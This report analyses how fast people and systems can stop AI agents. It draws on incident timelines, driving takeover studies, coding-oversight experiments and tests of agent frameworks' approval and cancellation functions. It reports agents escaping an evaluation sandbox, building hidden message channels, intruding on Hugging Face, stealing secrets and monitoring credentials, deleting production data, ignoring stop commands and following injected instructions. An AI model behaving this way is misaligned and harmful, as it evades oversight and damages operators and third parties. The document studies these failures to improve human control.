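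The times below are in UTC. They come from OpenAI, except the time of the last action, which comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents first use Artifactory to reach outside hosts. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
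| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives up confidential data for the first time |
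| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, 17:28 | A private dataset of 731 MB reaches OpenAI's test environment |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face's source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |

OpenAI had its first sign of trouble about 46 days before Hugging Face lost anything, and a security alert two weeks before. On 27 June, the responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call did not think that what they saw called for a stop. Neither of Perez's two missing elements quite fits this case, because OpenAI evidently had the technical means to end its own evaluation and needed no outside authorisation. It may also have been unclear who could make the decision, since OpenAI now plans to clarify who may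 pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves.

Stopping the run on 27 June probably would not have prevented the intrusion by itself. It would have limited the damage inside Artifactory, where agents kept working until the outage on 4 July. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to evaluations that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, and they got out through a different flaw. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to stop the whole class of evaluations until no route to the internet remained.

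OpenAI briefly stopped the agents when it took Artifactory offline on 5 July, removed their shared password and blocked the flaw it had found. OpenAI believed this had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Responders had come across the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that it existed or why it mattered. On 8 July, agents rebuilt the board by writing their messages into folder names.

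A stop in May might have changed more than a stop in June, because the model behind the rebuilt board had trained while the earlier board and the earlier route to the internet were open. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea of using Artifactory this way more obvious to the agents in July. If so, part of the harm was already in the model before the evaluation started, and halting a later run could not have removed it.

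Even after the restart, more than 76 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first loss at Hugging Face. Stopping the agents at any time in that period would have prevented every loss there. OpenAI dates its own detection to 19 July, eight days after the first loss, so a worker process that halts in 4 seconds instead of 40 would have made no difference.

### What Hugging Face could still save

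Hugging Face could see the attack only from its own side and had much less time to act. The first data to leave its systems included working credentials, which were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. Nobody could have read an alert in time to prevent that loss, but the company could compensate for it by cancelling the credentials.

The larger losses came later. Over 11 hours passed before the agents ran a command on a Hugging Face server, and 44 hours before they downloaded the source code. A complete stop on Saturday evening would have protected the source code and probably the 731 MB dataset, though it would not have prevented the intrusion.

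It is less clear when Hugging Face first noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on about 11 July. According to noze's summary of the company's account, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not given enough priority and nobody connected them while the attack was running. These accounts are compatible if "detecting" refers to the first signals rather than the moment people understood them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack began on a Saturday, so weekend staffing may have delayed the response by some hours.

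An early but partial stop may also have achieved little. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an attacker that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. Within 13 hours of running code on a single server, the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. Closing the original flaw at that point would have left their other routes open.

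Halting every agent at OpenAI would not have immediately cleared Hugging Face's servers. The agents had installed a script there that fetched a command file from a public dataset every five seconds. Once halted, the agents would have issued no new commands, but the script could still have carried out any that were waiting.

The end of the attack is poor evidence of how well the final stop worked, because many of the agents' runs broke off early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut network access. METR does not know why those runs broke off, but the defenders did not cause all of the decline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the evaluations.

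### Five and a half hours on 19 July

A separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure finally alerted the company. In this case, the time of the stop can be compared more exactly with the window in which a stop could have prevented irreversible effects. Responders first learned of the attack from an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory.

| Minutes after the alert | Time (UTC) | Event |
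|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 160 | 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords |
| 236 | 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 285 | 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on Artifactory |
| 334 | 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 772 | 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account |

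For the 956 secrets, W, measured from the alert, was about 160 minutes, and L was at least 334 minutes. A stop that took full effect within two and a half hours would have prevented the loss, and people can easily act that fast if someone treats the alert as urgent. The agents probably left traces before 12:03, so an operator watching for them would have had more time.

The stolen secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used them to interfere with monitoring, but the theft shows how stopping agents too slowly can put later monitoring alerts at risk.

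OpenAI does not give a single time when all effects ended. Responders started stopping runs at 17:37, but the administrator account remained for another seven hours. Shutting down work involving the wider family of research models took until 23 July, and on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version. The stop therefore took between hours and ten days, depending on whether one counts the effects of one evaluation or of every copy of the model.

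### When there are only seconds

At OpenAI, a person had an hour to step in and could have changed the outcome. That was hardly possible at PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the company's production database and every volume-level backup. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that this took roughly nine seconds, though the figure comes from incident reports rather than the researchers' own measurement and may be off by a few seconds. The agent was doing routine work on a test system and used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed deletions in production.

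The deletion lasted nine seconds, less than the 12 that the person on duty needed in the invoice example. The intervention window, W, may have been different, because it depends on when the first sign appeared. If the first sign was the start of the deletion, W was at most nine seconds for the last backup and shorter for whatever was deleted first. If software could have recognised that the agent was about to use a domain-management token for something else, the sign came earlier and W was longer. An automatic refusal before the first deletion would have prevented the loss, while a faster human response would probably have saved nothing.

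In some incidents, people who rely on the records have no time to stop the system before the harm is done. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left, so a person watching the log could not have stopped it. In another case, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and tricked the agent into queuing transfers. Nobody looked at the queue until 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth about $106,200, had gone. There was some time to stop those transfers, though how much is unknown. The owner needed someone or something to watch the queue more than a faster way to stop the agent.

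When an agent does many small harms in succession, each has its own commit point, so a faster stop limits the total harm. A director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start mass-deleting her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued. She had to go to her computer to end the process, and by then more than 200 e-mails had been permanently deleted. The study gives no times for these steps, so neither L nor the rate of deletion is known.

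If the agent deleted two e-mails a second (an invented rate), 200 deletions would mean a stop latency of 100 seconds. A stop that worked after 10 seconds would have saved 180 of those e-mails. A stop triggered by the first deletion could not have saved the first e-mail, however fast it worked.

Stopping an AI system also may not stop harmful actions it has already started. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot that handled network faults repeatedly sent out technicians and equipment by mistake while staff were trying to stop it. A faster stop would have reduced the number of false call-outs, but halting the bot did not recall the technicians who had already left, so the firm would still have needed to contact them.

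## How long does a person need to notice, judge and act?

In the invoice example, the person on duty took an illustrative 12 seconds to read the alert, decide and press stop, which was more than half of the total delay. The actual time depends on how long a person takes to notice that something needs attention, understand what is going on, decide whether to stop it, and give the command. These steps can overlap. Someone who presses stop first and investigates afterwards skips most of the understanding step, which is sensible if a needless stop does little harm.

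### Drivers taking over from automated cars

The best measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressure on the brake pedal beyond 10 percent. Putting hands back on the wheel doesn't count, because drivers do that in roughly the same time whatever the situation, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. It is therefore little evidence that they have understood the road ahead.

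Liang and colleagues calculate a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with manufacturer means from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. An earlier analysis of 520 cases from the research literature gives an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this research uses driving simulators, where reactions can differ substantially from those on the road.

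The table shows a few of the results that the review lists. Each pair of rows comes from a single study.

| Driver and situation | Mean takeover time (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, urgent, light traffic | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| Young, no other task, urgent, dense traffic | 3.52 | 1.17 |
| Young, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 3.61 | 1.79 |
| Old, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 4.33 | 1.84 |
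| Any age, watching a video, urgent, visual alert | 2.42 | 1.09 |
| Any age, watching a video, urgent, visual alert with vibration | 1.88 | 0.80 |

Dense traffic added about a second. The alarm and the pedals were the same, so the extra time presumably went into understanding the scene and choosing what to do. Adding vibration to a visual alert saved about half a second, probably because drivers noticed it sooner. Age made a difference in the reading study but had no significant effect in the study of traffic density.

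An average response time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Most people respond fairly quickly, but a minority need much longer. If the times of the young drivers who were reading follow a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for data of this shape, half of them respond within 3.2 seconds, but 1 in 20 needs more than 7 seconds and 1 in 100 more than 9.6. About 4 in 10 would miss a deadline set at the mean.

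The time available also affects how quickly people respond. Drivers with a longer warning tend to respond more slowly and drive better afterwards. Beyond some point, more warning brings little further benefit, and drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) therefore suggest that a car should predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer, which is the time left for an evasive manoeuvre once the driver has consciously resumed control. They varied the length of this buffer in a simulator experiment.

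Drivers do not drive well immediately after their first deliberate input. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed two simulator experiments and found that speed and weaving took eight to ten seconds to settle, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. A driver who responds in about 3 seconds may therefore need 11 to 13 seconds from the takeover request to regain good control of the car.

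A person doesn't need those extra seconds just to halt an agent, but does need them to take over half-finished work, for example to complete a database migration that the agent left in an inconsistent state.

Other differences make supervising software harder. Takeover time is measured from the car's alert, so it excludes the time needed to detect the problem, and an agent that is making a mistake often triggers no alert. An experienced driver can usually recognise an obstacle at a glance, while an agent's supervisor may have to read code or a long log. The driver is already in the seat, but the person on call may be asleep or busy with another alert. The driving figures are best read as what a trained person can do when they are present and get a clear warning, and most agent supervision will be slower.

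### Noticing when nothing raises an alarm

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they did little monitoring in real time. They mostly reviewed the results afterwards or tried to prevent trouble beforehand through settings, instructions and a jointly agreed plan. This may be a good use of their time, but a review after the run is too late to prevent an effect that became irreversible during it.

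Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest body of data on what users do. It covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, the user must approve each action. Newer users switched on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

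Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though the company acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate also does not show that users step in on time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of these sound like emergencies. The data also don't include the time between the first sign of a problem and the interruption, or whether the agent had already changed something the user wanted to protect.

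Turn length gives some idea of how closely a person would have to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute would usually return to finished work. The longest 1 in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within about three months, and few people would watch a scrolling log for that long.

Sometimes the agent stops itself, so the person doesn't have to notice a problem first. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and 11 percent of its pauses were requests for approval before an action. As in Nayebi's game, the agent then waits for the person's answer before acting, but this works only when the model recognises that it should ask.

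### Understanding what the agent has done

A person who is looking can still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the rest, it contained a silent defect, an error that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

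Participants found and fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. In 65 of the 71 cases they checked something beyond the required tests, but often these checks did not expose the defect. In one task, for example, the code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant.

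People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the defect, so the figures don't prove that five more minutes of checking would have exposed the defects people missed. They do suggest that understanding an agent's work takes minutes even when the work is a single short function, and that a supervisor has little chance of judging similar code correctly within seconds.

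An operator also can't rely on the reviewer's confidence. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Programming skill helped, with self-described beginners resolving about 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the second group had only six people. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. If the pattern holds in larger studies, a supervisor would be least prepared for an error that follows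 a run of good work, which is the usual situation with a capable agent.

The evidence a reviewer needs is often available before the failure. In 72 percent of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the record contradicted the agents' error before the run failed. They judged that human review could have caught the problem in 31 runs but was not the most direct remedy in any of them. No human reviewers took part, so that count is only the annotating model's estimate of what a careful person could have caught. Busy people would probably catch fewer problems.

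### Deciding, again and again

A person who understands the situation must still decide whether to stop the system. OpenAI's on-call staff understood much of what the agents were doing on 27 June but let the run continue. A decision takes longer when the person does not know how much harm is possible, what would be lost in a needless stop, or whether they are allowed to order a stop.

People may also disagree about which actions to allow. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately difficult, and had a language model play three reviewers who labelled each one as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure like Cohen's kappa, for more than two reviewers) of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Different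 attitudes to risk can therefore produce different labels for the same action, but disagreement between simulated reviewers is only a rough proxy for how much real supervisors would disagree.

Turan's main argument concerns what happens when these decisions pile up. He treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, and every request for approval spends some of it. In his model, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

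r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th action. By the 45th, the chance has fallen to 60 percent, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20 percent.

Turan combined this with a guard, a program that scores each action for risk and either lets it run or sends it to the reviewer. When the guard sent every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer soon began approving actions out of habit. When it sent 64 percent of actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them ran without review. An attacker can exploit this habit by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a guard that sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give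 the attack a 40 percent chance of success.

These percentages come from a simulation, and Turan tested no human reviewers. He acknowledges that his conclusion that too much review does harm follows largely from his assumption that attention declines. The model also leaves out rest and the time between requests, and its fresh reviewer never makes mistakes, unlike the participants in the coding study. An operator could not use 25 as a real capacity, but the reasoning that each extra request for approval leaves the reviewer less attentive to later ones is useful.

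In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument from a single shift to a whole career. They draw on decades of automation research to argue that supervising automated systems erodes the skills needed to supervise them. People who no longer do the work get out of practice and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when they suddenly have to step in. Agents make supervision harder because users have to approve actions, follow a plan with many steps and watch for side effects while trying to get a job done. After enough routine requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

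Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies on other people's studies, many of them about chatbots, essay writing or older kinds of automation, so the evidence that agents cause a lasting loss of supervisory skill is indirect. The coding study is consistent with part of the argument, since people with better programming skills caught more defects, but it did not follow anyone over time. If the argument is right, a response time measured when a company introduces an agent may underestimate how long people need a year later.

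### Giving the command

Acting should be the shortest step. It becomes slow when the person can't find the right control, has to work out which of several agents to stop, or presses something that doesn't work. The Meta director whose agent was deleting her e-mails had already noticed the problem, understood it and decided to stop the agent, but she lost time because the commands from her phone had no effect.

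*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a better control, which would show the person a selected view of the process, present the possible interventions, and let them start, end or revise one quickly. Herrmann ranks interventions by mental effort, using the example of a car that parks itself. If small children come near, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over tree roots, the driver can take the wheel for a while, or tell the car to turn sooner this time. Pausing takes the least thought, so it suits an emergency. A needless pause does little harm because the car can resume afterwards, which should make people less reluctant to pause it.

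Herrmann reports no timings. There also seems to be no published experiment that measures how long people take to issue a working stop command after the first detectable sign of trouble in a software agent. A controllability contract needs this human response time.

### Can better interfaces make people fast enough?

Researchers disagree about how much a better interface could achieve. Herrmann expects people to intervene effectively if the system gives them the right view and controls, and he does not want them to monitor it constantly. Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about current products but propose remedies, including deliberate pauses, displays that help people regain an overview, staff rotation and training to recognise fatigue. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people should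 instead be able to intervene when it matters.

The opposing view is that no interface will be enough for some tasks, because the agent acts too quickly or produces too much output. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person provides no meaningful control if they arrive after the consequential change or receive the wrong evidence. The paper has no data on users, so its argument depends on measurements made elsewhere.

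The driving studies partly support both sides on speed. A better alert saved half a second, and most drivers responded within a few seconds. Responding that quickly might have saved the last backup in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but only if someone had already been watching and an alarm had identified the deletion as it began. Even drivers with a clear warning are often too slow when they have less than a second or two to respond, and redesigning the screen will not change that.

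At the coding study's rate of 10.8 minutes per function, one person can review about 44 functions in an eight-hour day, while an agent that writes one a minute produces 480. Better tools might shorten each review considerably, but the study did not test any new interface. Participants resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. This suggests that people can learn where to look, although practice and easier tasks may account for some of the gain.

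The more promising way to reduce the volume is to show people fewer actions. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls from its customers, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. If software could pick those out reliably, a person would have to look at about 1 action in 125. But picking them out reliably is difficult. A language model classified the calls in Anthropic's sample, often without being able to tell whether an action was real or part of a test. On Turan's difficult cases, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer. Willison, a software developer, considers automatic approval in Claude Code safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 percent of cases.

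## What happens to work already under way when someone presses stop?

When someone presses stop on a web page, the page sends a message to the orchestrator, the program that hands out tasks and tracks which agents are running. The orchestrator then signals the worker to halt. The worker may be waiting for a tool, the code that carries out a single request, and the tool may be waiting for an outside service such as the payment gateway. An action the agent has already started took the same route earlier, so it is usually ahead of the stop. The action is in flight until it reaches its commit point.

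| The stop has reached | What it prevents | What can still commit |
|---|---|---|
| The interface | Nothing yet, even if the screen shows "stopping" | Everything |
| The orchestrator | New tasks | Tasks that workers have already accepted |
| The worker | The agent's next decision | A tool call that has already begun |
| The tool | Requests that the tool has not yet sent | Requests that have left for the outside service |
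| The outside service | Every covered request that has not committed | Nothing that the service can block |

### A stop that the model has to read

In-band stops instead rely on the model choosing to obey them. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested them on agents running a routine server health check, which takes several commands. After the first or second command, the agent received an instruction to halt, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

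None of the 40 runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped, and the agents issued about 2.5 further commands on average. They never mentioned the instruction to stop when it was in the output, and when it was in the conversation they always mentioned it but tended to finish the job first. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the instruction in the output.

These are older models, and current ones may behave differently, but compliance probably still varies with the model and the prompt. In a related test, a server's login banner told automated agents to keep out. GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs. When its instructions said the owner had authorised the check, it withdrew in only one of five.

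Munirathinam also had the harness check for the halt instruction and end the run itself. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, as the design guaranteed, while the same models stopped on their own in only 28 of 120. Because the harness checked after each tool returned its result, it could block the next action but could not recall one already sent.

### What agent frameworks do with a stop

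Developers often build the orchestrator and the worker on an agent framework, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and supplies ready-made functions for approval, cancellation and timeouts. The most detailed measurements of these functions come from *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint that Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, released in July 2026. He tested six frameworks against the four clauses mentioned earlier, which apply to the effects that an operator means to hold back:

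1. While a run waits for approval, no such effect occurs.
2. An effect that the person rejects never occurs.
3. When a run resumes after a pause, each effect occurs at most once.
4. Once the caller has been told of a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run occurs.

No vendor promises all this in a formal specification, so Khan infers the clauses from function names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing the whole workflow until outside input arrives. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say whether a breach is a bug or a deliberate choice, but the result is the same for an operator who presses "reject".

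Khan's probes are small programs that follow a fixed plan instead of using an AI model. Each tool writes one line to a log at the point where its effect would commit. He defined a breach beforehand, so each probe has a yes-or-no result. A breach can't be the result of a model's unpredictable behavior, but the probes don't show how often breaches would occur with real agents.

The most serious failure occurs when one action waits for approval while another that depends on it goes ahead. Suppose an agent plans, in the same step, to ask a person to approve closing a customer's account and to e-mail the customer that the account is closed. The framework suspends the approval request but sends the e-mail. If the person then rejects the closure, the customer has already been told that the account is closed. All five frameworks that offer approval before an action failed in this way. The sixth,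 CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

Resuming a run can also repeat an action that was already completed. For example, a task might charge a customer's card and then ask a person to approve shipping the goods. If the framework restarts the task from the beginning after the approval, it charges the card a second time. The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph both repeated the earlier action, and LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. Three other frameworks avoid it by saving completed work.

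Cancellation fails when the framework can stop waiting for a tool but cannot stop the tool itself. Say a tool needs five seconds to prepare and submit a payment, and the user cancels after two. The framework ends the run and reports the cancellation, but the tool keeps running on a separate thread and submits the payment three seconds later. Python can interrupt some tools while they wait, and cancellation worked where Khan tested those. The JavaScript version of LangGraph could not interrupt even that kind of tool. Whether cancelling prevents an effect can depend on a programming detail the user does not see.

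A timeout can go wrong in much the same way. A developer gives a tool ten seconds to place an order, the supplier's website is slow, and the framework reports a timeout. But the tool keeps working, and the order goes through at twelve seconds. Someone who assumes the order failed may well place it again.

| Framework | Effect beside a pending approval | Action repeated on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
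|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | No result | Yes, on a thread | Effect occurs, then the timeout appears |

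The results in the timeout column are not directly comparable. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout setting for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. OpenAI's kit does not let developers attach a timeout to a tool that it cannot interrupt, which is inconvenient but does not mislead them. With CrewAI, the caller waits past the deadline and receives the timeout error only after the effect has occurred.

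### Why a faster person can't close the approval gap

Answering an approval request quickly doesn't stop the e-mail, and Khan's measurements show why. LangGraph runs a workflow in steps, and all the actions in a step run together. The framework returns control to anything outside it, including the person who is supposed to decide, only when the step is over. By then the e-mail has been sent.

To test whether this depended on his hand-made examples, he generated 1,000 random workflows, each with three to eight tasks and one approval request, and ran them on LangGraph.

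| Where the effect stood | Occurred during the pause |
|---|---|
| In the same step as the approval request, on another branch | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the approval request | 0 of 363 |

The approval holds back whatever depends on it and prevents the framework from starting further steps. But it never holds back anything else that the agent started in the same step.

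Khan also varied the simulated person's response time from zero to two seconds. The neighbouring effect occurred in all 20 runs at each setting. Under the controllability contract, W is zero if the approval request is the first sign of trouble, because the effect commits before anyone can see the request.

When an approval request pauses only its own branch, effects in neighbouring branches can happen before the person has decided. The framework can prevent this by making those effects wait, but it then loses the speed gained by running actions together. Alternatively, a separate component can hold each effect until the person decides. Khan built such a component, SoundGate, which blocked these failures for every effect he routed through it.

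Switching to a different, sturdier kind of software solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that keeps long-running business processes going through crashes. As designed, Temporal did not repeat completed actions when it resumed. But while one action awaited approval, another alongside it still took effect, and nothing in Temporal's documentation suggests otherwise. Tools learn of a cancellation when they report back to the engine, so cancellation worked for a tool that reported regularly, but a tool that did not report back kept running and produced its effect.

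### How often a real agent would trigger it

The approval gap does harm only if an agent starts a consequential action in the same step as the approval request. Khan first measured how often models plan this way. He gave them ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted the runs in which a model called a consequential tool and at least one harmless look-up in the same turn. GPT-4o did so in 14 percent of the runs he included, Llama 3.3 70B in 8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 percent and DeepSeek's V4-flash in none.

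He then tested live models in LangGraph on three of the tasks most likely to produce such plans. An effect occurred during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18 percent: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model produced the risky plan, the effect occurred during the pause. GPT-4o's results were similar on LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and on the JavaScript version of LangGraph (143 of 300).

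The 18 percent comes from a test workflow that put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the branch next to it. The random workflows suggest that a developer who placed the action after the approval would have been safe. The live runs confirm how LangGraph handles the risky layout and show that models do produce plans that can trigger this behavior. They don't measure how many developers use that layout.

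The gap mostly had no effect on tasks that Khan had not written. He recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of customer-service episodes for a shop and an airline. Of the 431 turns with tool calls, 71 included an action that would need approval, and none of those 71 also included a look-up. The models generally gathered information in parallel and then made their changes one at a time. GPT-4o issued two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns that included an action needing approval, but Claude never did.

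Whether a model issues several actions at once seems to depend on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that consist of two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. He chose those jobs because their actions are independent, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. But 45 of the 115 shop tasks in τ-bench and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions, so tasks with several such actions are not unusual.

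An attacker can also make a model produce the risky plan. Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket and ran four models on it 100 times each. GPT-4o followed the instruction 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini never. All 121 refunds went out during the pause that should have held them. Operators therefore can't rely on a model's habit of acting one step at a time when an attacker is trying to make it act otherwise.

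### How far to trust the measurements

*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by one author, who also built the gate he recommends. Its strongest evidence comes from the probes, which are deterministic and produced the same results in at least three computing environments. Anyone can rerun them without paying for a model. However, they describe particular releases, and an update could change any cell of the table. He did not measure how likely a given company's agent is to leak an effect.

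Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers for outside confirmation and found 13 direct reports from other people. Six concerned repeated actions, five concerned approvals running in parallel and two concerned cancellation. One of the cancellation reports came from a LlamaIndex user whose code ran to the end after a cancellation or a timeout. That matches the cancellation probe of LlamaIndex, but the timeout probe found no breach. None of the five approval reports describes the worst case, in which an effect occurs while somebody is still deciding. That case may be rare, or operators may not notice it.

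The maintainers' side is known mainly through Khan's account. A maintainer filed an issue about the lack of a proper barrier for several pending approvals, and it was still open as a possible enhancement in July 2026. Khan reported a related fault to LangGraph, in which a crash while the framework is saving its progress can make it repeat an action. He writes that several developers reproduced this on other machines and that three proposed fixes followed. These reproductions independently support the finding of repeated actions, but not the approval gap.

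### When other agents have already used the bad output

When several agents work together, some may have read another agent's faulty result before anyone raises the alarm. Stopping the agent that produced the result does not remove it from the other agents' memory.

In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) compared the stop controls built into LangGraph and A2A, a Google protocol that agents use to hand each other tasks. They ran the same workflows on both and planted a fault, either bad data or a rogue agent that also launched undeclared actions and tasks. After the alert, they used one control and counted the run as clean if no contaminated effect followed. They also measured how much healthy work survived without having to be redone.

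| Control | Clean runs, bad data | Clean runs, rogue agent | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 94% |
| A2A: block its output | 0 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block the output and resume | 6 of 18 | 3 of 6 | – |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint and rerun | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 16% |

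The controls that reliably ended the harm also threw away most or all of the healthy work. Returning to a checkpoint is a possible compromise, but it repeated 25 actions in the outside world, much as resuming a run repeated the card charge. Zhan and colleagues designed the comparison to show the advantage of their system, which traces who has read the bad data and holds only the actions that depend on it.

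Cancelling a LangGraph run was clean in all 24 cases in the table. Khan's different result can also be right, because he cancelled runs while a tool was in the middle of an action. In the workflows of Zhan and colleagues, agents had, at the time of the alert, issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that a stop could still have prevented. Cancelling a run works well against actions that have not started, and the two studies together suggest that an operator should test it both before an action starts and while one is under way.

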